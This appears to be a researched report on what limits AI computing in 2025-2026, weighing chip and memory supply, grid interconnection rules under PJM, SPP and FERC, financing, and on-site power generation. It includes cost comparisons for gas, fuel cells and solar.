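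These percentages affect how easily the designers can get more of each component. Phones and personal computers also need advanced logic dies, so an AI company that wants more can outbid a phone maker. But if AI chips already use nearly all the packaging capacity, there are few other buyers to outbid, and getting more requires new production lines. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this packaging, raised its capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 at the end of 2025. The packaging shortage was worst in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and memory then became the bottleneck.

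The buyers' behavior is more convincing evidence of a shortage than the share above 90%. Epoch AI based its estimate of the memory supply on the market's value, and a factory that sells nearly everything to AI companies could in principle still have idle machines. But according to Epoch AI, the three main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had effectively sold all the memory they could make, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the machines to equip them. A company with plenty of chips but no electricity to run them would have little reason to make such an offer.

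The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. This doesn't by itself show that memory prices rose, because much of the extra money bought more memory. The designers made more chips, and newer chips hold more, with 288 gigabytes of HBM in Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 in the older H200. Epoch AI and the IEA both expect memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Epoch AI also expects the supply of advanced logic to get tighter as Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, move to a newer manufacturing process.

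Electricity itself is more like logic chips than memory chips, because AI uses only a few percent of America's electricity and could outbid other customers in an ordinary market. It often can't, because a new customer first has to be connected to the grid, and a high bid doesn't remove the need for the grid operator's studies and construction. In June 2026 the magazine Works in Progress called the availability of electricity the main bottleneck to growth, but attributed this to the difficulty of connecting data centers and power plants to the grid rather than to an energy shortage. Epoch AI could accept most of that. Ostrovsky also says that grid connections have held AI companies back, but expects the supply of power to catch up.

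### What sold-out clouds and rising rents show

By November 2026, the large blocks of capacity that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells under long commitments were largely sold out through 2027, according to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Customers had already taken part of 2028. AWS was reserving some capacity for customers who pay as they go, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Jassy had an interest in saying this, since it reassures shareholders and encourages customers to commit early. But engineers who discussed his remarks reported trouble getting ordinary servers on demand from AWS and other cloud companies.

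All this is good evidence that computing is scarce, but it doesn't show whether chips or power is the limit. A cloud company sells out at 100 MW whether it has chips for 100 MW and power for 150 MW or the reverse. Even the shortage of ordinary servers is ambiguous, because they too need both memory chips and electricity.

The price of a GPU-hour, an hour's use of one AI chip in somebody else's data center, rose by roughly 30% in 2026. This increase also doesn't show whether power or chips is scarcer, because the customer is renting a chip that the owner has already installed, powered and cooled. A shortage of either chips or places to run them would raise the rent.

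It would be more informative to compare that rent with the separate prices of chips and powered space. Suppose the rent for a working chip rises by 30%. If chips are scarce, the price of a new, uninstalled chip should rise too, because its owner can earn the higher rent. If power is scarce, an uninstalled chip is worth little until someone finds a place to plug it in, so most of the extra rent should go to the owners of powered buildings. Both could happen to some degree, since different buyers have different shortages.

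The financing study contains a hint that powered buildings have a scarcity value. Three of the five developers that raised money to house Anthropic's chips, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, came from Bitcoin mining, which also depends on large power connections. Epoch AI lists a large connection, finished grid studies and permits among what distinguishes such a site from an empty field. Google guarantees part of the rent, though in at least one case it received the right to buy shares in the developer in return. These deals show that tenants and lenders value the sites highly, but without rents for comparable buildings, it's hard to say how much of that value comes from the electricity.

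### Money as a third candidate

The Information has also published a claim that capital is the main bottleneck. Huang estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. If the consulting firm McKinsey is right that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, the total cost would approach $7 trillion. The claim about capital accompanied a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing and must raise a lot of money to do so. These companies probably do find capital scarce, but they would also benefit if investors believed the industry needed only more money.

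The Anthropic deals are a better test. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI found nearly that much borrowing connected with the plan, including the $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Much of the borrowing was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

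A company created to finance Anthropic's chips borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips together with Google, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection and asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Their rate is higher partly because they are repaid last.

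From this, the study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. But Anthropic is a favorable example. Its revenue has grown faster than that of any comparable company, and it had suppliers willing to take on some of the risk because they profit when it buys more chips. A smaller company without such suppliers may be limited by how much it can borrow. The largest companies showed little sign of running short of money in early 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the big cloud companies' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter, almost exactly what Epoch had projected in February, and was on course for $770 billion over the year.

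AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, 2026, The Next Web reported. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The Anthropic study appeared in August, so we can't tell from it whether lenders would be as generous now.

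A fall in share prices doesn't shut down chips that are already running, and companies have already signed contracts for most of the equipment arriving in the next few months. If money becomes scarce, it will therefore probably not affect the amount of computing in operation until 2027 or later, though it could affect heavily indebted companies like Oracle sooner. An Abilene expansion that fails over financing is already an example of money being the limit, but only at one site and for one pair of companies.

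### How constraints take turns

Chips usually arrive in a steady stream, but a building or a grid connection adds a lot of capacity on a single day. Take a company that starts with chips and power for 100 MW and receives chips for another 50 MW each quarter. In the third quarter it opens a building with power for 200 MW. All figures are in megawatts of IT power:

| Quarter | Chips | Power | Running | Binding constraint |
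|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 100 | Power |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 | Power |
| 3 | 250 | 300 | 250 | Chips |
| 4 | 300 | 300 | 300 | Both |
| 5 | 350 | 300 | 300 | Power |

In the second quarter, the chief executive could truthfully complain that the company has chips it can't plug in. Three months later, the company has room for 50 MW of chips it doesn't have. The company hasn't planned badly, and neither moment is a good guide to whether power or chips is scarcer across the industry.

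Whether power or chips is scarcer also depends on location, partly because chips are much easier to move than grid connections. If a data center in Virginia is delayed two years for lack of power, its owner may send the chips to Texas, so a power shortage can limit the Virginia site while hardly affecting total computing capacity. For the same reason, a list of delayed data centers overstates the computing lost worldwide. However, the chips can only go to a building with suitable cooling and spare power.

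*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, treats a country's AI output as limited by whichever is scarcer, power or chips. It describes the United States as limited by energy and China, which export controls have cut off from the best chips, as limited by compute. This is plausible as a comparison between the two countries, but it doesn't mean that electricity limits every American company.

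CSIS and Epoch AI conflict less than their headlines suggest, because CSIS wrote about how fast companies can build in the United States and Epoch AI looked at how many chips the world's factories can make. In early 2025, a shortage of chip packaging could limit the number of new chips worldwide while a shortage of grid connections kept some finished chips out of use in the United States.

### The likeliest answer for late 2026

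Chips are probably still the tighter limit on the world's AI computing, and memory is the tightest part of the chip supply. If power had been the main limit for long, buyers would have accumulated unused chips and cut their orders. Instead they bought all the memory available and offered to help pay for more factories. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

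Power is a serious constraint on individual data centers. It often determines where they are built and when they open, and at some American sites a lack of power is clearly what keeps chips from running. Nobody publishes a count of chips in storage, which would do the most to settle the question. If chips waited an average of three months for power, getting it earlier would make the running fleet about a fifth larger. If they waited a year, the fleet would double, and CSIS would have the stronger argument. A year's wait across the whole industry is hard to reconcile with the intense competition for memory, but a few months is quite plausible.

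The balance may shift toward power as chip production grows. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips. That is an eighth of all the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. At the 2025 fleet's average of a little under 2 kW of facility power per H100-equivalent, those chips would need almost 4 GW, or three times the planned capacity of the eight buildings at Abilene. Newer chips use less power for the same work, so the real figure is lower, but a single quarter's output still needs a few gigawatts. If memory becomes easier to get after 2027 and grid connections still take years, many more companies will have Nadella's problem of chips without the power to run them.

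## How a data center gets a grid connection

Even if chips limit the world's total AI computing, a data center can't open without power, and most need a grid connection to get it. Interconnection covers the studies, contracts and construction between a company's request for power and the start of delivery. In northern Virginia it has taken up to seven years, while a data center may take only one or two years to build.

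The steps are much the same across American utilities, though the details differ. Most of the examples below come from two grid operators: PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states, and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in 17 states from northern Texas to Montana.

### From the request to the first megawatt

A company first tells the local utility how much power it wants, where, and by what date. A data center is usually a retail customer, like a household, so the utility requests transmission service from the regional grid operator on its behalf.

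The request often requires a fee and a deposit. SPP charges a nonrefundable $10,000 fee and takes a $100,000 deposit for its main study, plus another $200,000 if the site needs a more detailed simulation, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. FERC expects the deposits to discourage speculative requests. But at Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, a 100 MW data center could cost $5 billion, and the fee and deposits total at most $310,000, less than 0.01% of that.

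In the load study, engineers add the data center to a computer model of the network. They check whether any line or transformer would overload when demand is high, including when another piece of equipment has failed. They may also simulate how the grid behaves over fractions of a second, because data centers can all switch to backup power at the same moment. In July 2024, after a fault on a Virginia transmission line, data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost at once, and operators had to reduce generation to match the lower demand.

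SPP advertises a 90-day study for large loads that come with new or planned generation. PJM's tariff, the rulebook that FERC approves, has no standard procedure of this kind, and developers have complained to FERC about unclear timelines and delays in PJM.

If the existing network can't carry the new load, the engineers design upgrades. Some equipment, such as a short line from the site to the nearest substation, serves only the data center, while network upgrades strengthen parts of the grid that everyone uses. A new high-voltage line takes years, but a utility can sometimes carry more power on an existing one by hanging better wires on the same towers, or by using sensors that show when cool, windy weather raises the line's capacity. Advocates of these technologies told FERC that installation often takes one to three years. Trabish (2026), in *Power system plans to meet large-load demand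 miss near-term solutions*, reports that some analysts think regional planners neglect these technologies.

A customer normally pays for grid equipment that only it uses, but the cost of network upgrades may be spread over many customers. For its major regional lines, PJM splits half the cost among its zones by peak demand and the other half by how much each zone uses the line. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's part of PJM, mostly from data centers, had led to some $12 billion of transmission investment across the region. That is $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or about 2% of what a gigawatt of data center can cost. Data center owners could afford to pay all of it, and the dispute is over whether they have to.

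The contract then sets the maximum demand, the payments and a timetable for reaching full load. Many data centers initially draw far less power than their developers eventually want, so a utility may have to build for demand that won't arrive for years.

The utility can now order its equipment. The longest waits are usually for transformers, which take four or five years according to NYU DRI. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for large power transformers at about two and a half years in mid-2025. High-voltage circuit breakers, the switches that isolate a faulty line before it damages other equipment, can also take years. A utility can order before the customer signs, but if the project fails, the utility has to find another use for the equipment.

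Crews can build the substation and lines while the transformers are on order. Before the site is energized, technicians test the protective equipment and communication links. In SPP, the grid operator must also be able to disconnect a large load remotely, and the site may not normally change its draw by more than 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1,000 MW campus takes 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

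When steps run in parallel, the slowest one determines how long they take together. Suppose the study takes 12 months, the contract 3, manufacturing the transformers 48, and final installation and testing 6, and the utility finishes all other construction while it waits for the transformers. The connection then takes 69 months, most of it spent waiting for the transformers. Cutting the study to 3 months would reduce the total to 60, while getting the transformers in 24 months would reduce it to 45.

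### The queue for power plants and the queue for large loads

In many regions, data centers and power plants go through different procedures to connect to the grid, with different studies, fees and deadlines. A data center takes electricity from the network, while a power plant adds it, so the operator has to check that the lines can carry the plant's output away. People often cite the length of the power plant queue as evidence of how long data centers wait, but the two waits can differ.

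The power plant queue is slow. PJM's tariff still contains transitional rules for plants that applied between April 2018 and September 2021. In September 2026, FERC rejected a complaint from Oklo, a nuclear company that wanted PJM to put its 750 MW Virginia project back into the current round of studies. Oklo said that missing the round would delay the project by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*). Such delays hurt data centers indirectly, because a region that can't connect new plants quickly has less electricity to offer new customers.

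The large-load queue is easier to join. In Texas it had grown to 438 GW by mid-2026, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. That is about three times the 148 GW of connections that all American data centers would need in 2030 under Smith and colleagues' assumptions. The queue includes other industries and later years, but even so, most of it can't become data centers this decade. *Data Centers and the US Grid* also notes that forecasts of electricity demand far exceed what the supply of chips could support.

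Some of the excess comes from counting the same data center more than once. Suppose a developer wants one 200 MW site and doesn't know which utility can serve it first. It applies to five utilities, which adds a total of 1,000 MW to their queues for a data center that will use 200. Each utility sees only one plausible request. Other applicants have no tenant and perhaps no financing. They want a place in line that they can sell with the land, and an early place becomes more valuable as the wait gets longer.

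Engineers spend time studying these requests, and when a project is dropped, the study results for genuine customers nearby become wrong. Utilities may also build lines that nobody needs. The requests distort forecasts too. Exelon told FERC that its Chicago utility, ComEd, had reported 11 GW of expected growth by 2040, up from the 5 GW it reported a year earlier.

Forecasts can fall just as quickly. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new generating capacity, mainly for data centers. In November 2026, after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Some of the data centers dropped from the forecasts may only be delayed. But if a few months of better accounting can remove most of a shortage,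 the length of a queue is a poor measure of how scarce power is.

### What FERC decided in 2026

In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority, telling each to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. This was faster than writing a general rule, which the American Action Forum estimated would probably have taken two to five years.

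The order to PJM begins with a definition. A large load would be a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that needs at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Data centers connected behind a power plant's own meter fall under a separate proceeding. FERC then made preliminary findings that PJM's rules were inadequate in several respects:

- PJM should accept requests at any time and finish each study within 60 to 90 days. Applicants should pay a fee they can't get back, meet stricter requirements at each stage and disclose any similar requests they have made elsewhere.
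- Studies should consider ways to get more out of existing lines, and explain the choice if the utility builds conventional upgrades instead.
- PJM should publish the upgrades that large loads require and what they cost. Whoever buys the transmission service should guarantee a minimum payment, with collateral, in case the data center turns out smaller than planned or never opens.
- Customers that are willing to cut their use at difficult times should have a kind of transmission service that reflects this.
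- PJM should have clear rules for power plants that serve a large load close by.

The 60-to-90-day limit applies only to the study, so the orders don't give a data center the right to electricity within three months. They also preserve existing contracts as far as possible.

The orders don't apply in large parts of the Southeast and West, which have no regional grid operator. The law firm White & Case points out that FERC has left its original proceeding open and could act later. The orders also don't cover most of Texas, because its main grid is largely separate from the rest of the country and the state regulates it.

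States keep substantial authority even in the regions that FERC's orders cover. They decide who may sell electricity to a data center and on what terms, where the data center may be built, and how much each class of retail customer pays for transmission. FERC can require PJM to disclose that a transmission line was built for a data center, but only a state regulator can keep the cost of that line out of household bills.

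In August 2026, PJM proposed that, starting in June 2027, it would respond to a shortage by first cutting power to new data centers of 50 MW or more that hadn't arranged new generating capacity. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Data centers are mostly retail customers, and a wholesale grid operator can't decide which retail customers to cut off, as Gayed (2026) explains in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*. FERC kept only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads. It still allows a service that a utility can choose for a flexible customer, which it had asked for in June.

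The operators' answers were originally due on August 17, according to the law firm Linklaters. Five of them filed substantial proposals in mid-November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study power plants and large loads together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint study makes technical sense because a new plant near a new data center can make some upgrades unnecessary, but a one-year review is at least four times as long as FERC had in mind.

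### Power now, with interruptions

Firm service is available at all hours, apart from emergencies. A grid operator has to be able to provide it even on the day of the year when the grid is most strained, so a data center may wait for an upgrade that it would need for only a few hours. Non-firm service lets the data center start earlier if it accepts interruptions.

SPP has gone furthest with temporary, interruptible service. In June 2026 FERC approved its Conditional High Impact Large Load Service (CHILLS), which lets a data center use whatever transmission capacity is available for up to seven years while it waits for upgrades or for enough generation to qualify for firm service. SPP can cut the data center's supply when lines are congested or the system is in an emergency, Utility Dive reports. The seven-year limit is meant to keep customers from treating the arrangement as permanent.

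This arrangement makes sense for many companies. Suppose that firm service would take three years and that a non-firm customer loses 5% of its hours until then. The customer still gets the equivalent of 2.85 years of computing it would otherwise have missed, on chips that last about five years. But nobody can guarantee the 5%, because the number of interruptions depends on the weather, power plant failures and how many other customers connect nearby. A lender may also ask what happens if the upgrades aren't finished after seven years.

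SPP offers another shortcut for a power plant built specifically for a large load and no more than two substations away from it. Because the plant may serve only that load, SPP can study its effect on the local area without waiting for the main queue for power plants. PJM, too, is introducing interim non-firm service, for data centers that share a connection with a power plant. This service should give them access to the grid before all the upgrades are complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

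### Where the 76 GW comes from

Non-firm service works because the grid has spare capacity in most hours. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that the grid could serve 76 GW of new load if data centers gave up 0.25% of their annual use. This is the estimate that Ostrovsky cites.

For example, a grid that has met a peak demand of 100 GW, and could do so again, could connect 5 GW of data centers without a new power plant. The data centers would run constantly except when everyone else used more than 95 GW, when they would cut their use to keep total demand at 100 GW. If that happened in 40 hours of the year and the cuts averaged 2.5 GW, the data centers would give up 100 GWh, or about 0.23% of the 43,800 GWh they would use running all year.

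The Duke researchers used several years of hourly data for 22 areas that together account for about 95% of the country's peak demand. In each area, they looked for the largest constant load they could add without exceeding past summer and winter peaks, if the new customers gave up a set share of their electricity. The total was 76 GW with a share of 0.25%, 98 GW with 0.5%, and 126 GW with 1%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few hours of flexibility.

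The new customers would rarely have to shut down completely. In the study, they cut their use by roughly a quarter on average during about 85 hours a year. Smith and colleagues' projections imply that the average power draw of American data centers will grow by 52 GW between 2024 and 2030, so 76 GW would in theory be more than enough.

The study's estimate leaves out several constraints. It assumes that power can flow freely within each area, but a lack of local lines and substations delays many data centers. It also assumes that the system can meet its old peak at any time, but operators shut many plants for maintenance in spring and autumn. The spare capacity also may not be where developers want it. The study found about 18 GW in PJM at a 0.5% cut, while PJM expected data centers to add 30 GW to its peak between 2024 and 2030. Developers also can't use the national total to determine whether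 a particular substation has room.

Some evidence suggests that data centers can cut their power use as the study assumes. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours on a day of high demand. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected more urgent ones. Google has also reduced machine-learning work when a Nebraska utility's grid was strained. These trials show that the software works and that a cut of about the right size is possible. But the Phoenix cluster drew well under a megawatt, and Emerald has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the software. A data center full of urgent customer requests also has less work it can postpone, so it would need batteries or generators, or would have to send requests elsewhere.

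The cost of interruptions isn't a serious obstacle. By the earlier estimate, leaving a gigawatt of chips idle wastes about $7 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of their time costs about $17.5 million. Getting power a month earlier is worth over $500 million. Data center owners have more reason to worry about interruptions that come without warning, last longer than promised or break the guarantees they have given their own customers. A contract that caps the hours of interruption would probably persuade more of them than another trial would.

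### What a utility can demand

If a utility builds a substation for a data center that never opens, someone still has to pay for it. Utilities and state regulators have therefore written large-load tariffs, which are standard terms for very big customers. These tariffs typically require a contract of ten years or more, a minimum payment, collateral and a fee for leaving early.

Under AEP Ohio's tariff, which the state's regulator approved in July 2025, a new data center of more than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. That term includes up to four years for the data center to build up its load. A customer that contracts for 200 MW and uses 80 MW pays for 170 MW. The data center must also show that it can afford the obligation, and pay an exit fee if it cancels.

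AEP Ohio's queue fell from about 30 GW of requests before the tariff to about 13 GW afterward. Some serious projects may have gone to other states, but the customers most likely to leave were those who had never expected to use the power, because a customer that expects to use 200 MW loses little by promising to pay for 170. A long-term commitment is a much better test of whether a proposed data center is real than SPP's deposits are.

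Virginia's regulator approved similar terms for Dominion in November 2025. Large customers will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity, but only 60% of their contracted generation capacity. The lower minimum for generation makes sense because the utility can sell a power plant's unused output elsewhere, while a substation built for one campus may have no other use.

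State tariffs, however, protect only other customers of the same utility. A regional grid operator may have planned lines across several states for a data center that never appears, and the Kansas regulator told FERC that its own minimum-payment plan can't prevent this. FERC's proposed agreements would partly address this problem by requiring a guaranteed payment toward the transmission owner's costs, based on the number of megawatts requested.

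### Why a utility can't charge what a connection is worth

These terms mainly protect the utility and its other customers from loss, though they can look like leverage because a data center without another source of power has to accept most of them. FERC expects any payment under its proposed agreements to count toward the revenue the transmission owner is allowed to collect, so the money reduces what other customers owe rather than adding to the owner's profit.

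Regulators limit the revenue of a utility like this:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the money invested in lines, substations and other equipment, less what customers have already paid off. Suppose a utility spends $1.2 billion on upgrades for a 1 GW data center, half of it from shareholders, and the regulator allows them a 10% return. The shareholders earn about $60 million in the first year, and less as the equipment depreciates. The data center's owner would lose about $7 billion from a year's delay, more than a hundred times as much. If the utility could auction its next available connection, it would earn far more than regulated rates allow.

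A utility generally can't charge data centers as much as they are willing to pay, because its rates must be reasonable and it may not favor one customer over another without good cause. A utility with a monopoly also has a duty to serve any customer in its territory who accepts the approved terms. It can make a data center wait until grid upgrades are ready, but it can't normally refuse service to get a better price. In some states a utility can negotiate a special contract with a large customer, but the regulator usually has to approve it.

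Grid operators also have little power to refuse a connection. In November 2025 PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM should connect large data centers only when it had enough transmission and generating capacity to serve them reliably, according to the *Motion for Acceptance of Late-Filed Answer and Answer* (2025) from OPSI, which represents the state regulators in PJM's territory. FERC denied the complaint and said it was dealing with the same problems in other cases, RTO Insider reported.

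A regulated utility gains from data centers mainly by building more, because each new substation enlarges its rate base. It therefore has good reason to want these customers and to approve generous upgrades. Its influence is mostly over timing, since it carries out many of the studies, orders the transformers and assigns the crews. A developer therefore has reason to stay on good terms with it.

### The Irish alternative

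Ireland has one national energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, and one national transmission operator. In December 2025, the commission took a step similar to one PJM would attempt eight months later, but without having to share authority with 13 states.

To get a grid connection, a new Irish data center must provide generation or storage to match its request, either on its site or nearby. This generation or storage must take part in the wholesale electricity market, so it can help the whole country when supply is short. Within six years, the data center must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity from Ireland. PJM's rejected plan would have let a developer avoid such obligations by agreeing to be cut off first.

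The Irish rule deters speculation more effectively than a deposit, since few people will buy a power plant to hold a place in the queue. But it makes building in Ireland more expensive, and it doesn't add capacity to a congested transmission line. Many American companies have started buying their own generators and batteries even though no rule requires it, because they expect to get power sooner that way than from the grid.

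## Building power plants at the data center

A data center builder can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power, because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Some of these data centers never connect to the grid, while others run on their own generators for a few years and connect later. The builder still has to wait for equipment, fuel and permits, and saves time only if those arrive sooner than the grid connection would.

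### Large gas turbines

A gas turbine burns natural gas and uses the hot, expanding gas to turn a generator. A combined-cycle plant, the most efficient kind of gas plant, also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 study by Thomas from the research firm Cleanview, reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries control about 80% of the market for the large turbines these plants need.

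All three turbine manufacturers have long order books. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's orders and reservations reached 116 GW in the summer of 2026, up from the 62 GW the company reported in October 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the latest quarter, signed up another 20 GW, and is now selling turbines for delivery in 2031. Siemens Energy had 69 GW on order and a wait of about three years. Installing a large turbine takes another one to two years, so even a builder that ordered from Siemens Energy today might not have power before 2031.

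Price isn't the main obstacle. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) uses a cost of $2,000 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants and $1,375 for plants without the steam stage. Utility Dive reported that in October 2025 an analyst suggested $2,500 per kilowatt for American turbine orders, and GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, agreed that this was roughly the market price. At that price, a 1 GW plant would cost $2.5 billion, or 5% of what a gigawatt of data center can cost.

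Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to raise its yearly output from 20 GW to 30 GW by 2030, though an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas expects the decision to depend on firm orders. An empty factory would cost a manufacturer far more than a customer's delay does. Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). If they are right, more factories would be profitable, but the company sells turbines and so has reason to sound optimistic.

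### Smaller machines and fuel cells

Only one of the 59 American data centers in Thomas's study plans to use large turbines. Many of the others have ordered aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines and typically produce 20 to 50 MW each. Crusoe ordered ten, with a total capacity of 360 MW, for the Stargate campus in Abilene in December 2024 and had them in place by January 2026. GE Vernova says it can install its 35 MW trailer-mounted model in 14 days, not counting the time it takes the customer to get one.

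Even these are now hard to find. One supplier rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s. In December 2025, Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. That is about $1,000 per kilowatt, which is a good price if the turbines work. According to Thomas, Crusoe's chief executive said the company had bought every turbine it could get and still had racks of chips without power. Nadella made a similar complaint about Microsoft, and neither account includes the number of chips.

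Small turbines use more fuel per kilowatt-hour than combined-cycle plants. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates that electricity from aeroderivative plants of 10 to 20 MW costs 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in eastern Colorado. Its estimate for large combined-cycle plants is much lower, close to the price of grid power.

Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a truck's engine, and most produce less than 5 MW. In January 2026, 2 GW of Caterpillar engines were ordered for the planned Monarch campus in West Virginia, for delivery from September 2026 to August 2027. At about 2 MW each, the campus would have around a thousand engines. If one failed, the campus would lose about 0.1% of its power, whereas a data center that relies on a single 400 MW turbine would lose all its power if the turbine failed. But nobody has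 run so many of these engines at one site, and they too use more fuel than a combined-cycle plant. Martos found that planned engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW.

Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines. Bloom Energy, the leading manufacturer, makes about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and plans to reach 2 GW by the end of 2026. Plans for Project Jupiter alone, the Stargate campus in New Mexico, call for 2.45 GW. American Electric Power, a utility, placed a $2.65 billion order with Bloom in January 2026. If the order is for the 900 MW of fuel cells planned for a Wyoming campus, which the companies haven't confirmed, the price is about $2,900 per kilowatt. Bloom's contract with Nebius, signed in May, calls for 328 MW of fuel cells to guarantee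 about 250 MW, which gives an idea of how much extra capacity is needed for reliability. Operations under that contract are due to begin within the year.

A builder can also put its data center beside a power plant that is already running and take part of its output. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) lists partnerships with power generators among the strategies that data center companies pursued in 2025. The builder doesn't have to wait for a turbine, so the time needed depends mostly on electrical work and on federal rules that are still changing. The plant's owner will want at least the price it could get by selling to the grid. If the plant is nuclear, its reactor stops for refueling every year or two, so the data center needs backup power. The main limit is the number of suitable plants. The arrangement adds no electricity to the region, so other customers lose what the data center takes.

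### What a year's delay costs

Solar panels with batteries show the trade-off between speed and price most clearly. The electricity is expensive, but Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a solar site takes only two years to build. They modeled the same data center at 4,317 locations across the continental United States, powered by solar with batteries, by a gas plant with diesel backup, or by the grid.

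The solar site can be wired for direct current (DC) throughout or for alternating current (AC), which the grid uses. Panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, so a DC site avoids several conversions that waste energy and needs fewer panels and batteries. In the model, this makes electricity 18% cheaper on average. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, for example, it costs 27 cents per kWh with DC and 33 cents with AC.

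The study's main example is a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 12,500 servers. Each server draws at most 8.5 kW, so all of them together draw at most 106 MW. Cooling and a 5% safety margin bring the design load, the most that the power system has to supply, to about 131 MW.

By ordinary cost, the grid usually wins. In East Texas and Georgia, industrial customers pay less than 6 cents per kWh. But that comparison ignores what the chips could have earned while their owner waited for power. Newkirk and colleagues value this time at $2.40 per chip per hour, the market price for renting an H100. They reason that an owner who can't get that much value out of a chip should rent it to someone who can. A year's delay therefore costs:

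100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $2.1 billion

The study adds this to the cost of the electricity:

speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of power + rental value of idle chips) ÷ electricity delivered

The sums cover about 27 years from the start of construction, and a 7% discount rate gives later years less weight. The table below applies the formula to the 131 MW example. It uses the study's cost of 27 cents for DC solar in West Texas and assumes a grid price of 6 cents and an average draw of 105 MW. All costs are in cents per kWh.

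| Source of power | Wait | Ordinary cost | Idle chips | Speed-adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 2 years | 27 | 41 | 68 |
| Grid | 3 years | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Grid | 4 years | 6 | 90 | 96 |

Solar electricity costs more than four times as much as grid electricity here, but solar is still slightly better if a grid connection takes three years and much better if it takes four. Both options involve a wait of at least two years, so only the grid's additional delay affects the comparison.

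In the full model, a grid connection takes between two and a half and five years, depending on the state. A gas plant takes four, because the turbine takes three years to arrive and about a year of construction has to wait for it. On these assumptions, DC solar has the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85% of locations and the grid does in the other 15%. Gas hardly ever does, since places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. If gas plants take only three years, solar has the lowest cost in about 55% of locations, gas in 35%, and the grid in 9%.

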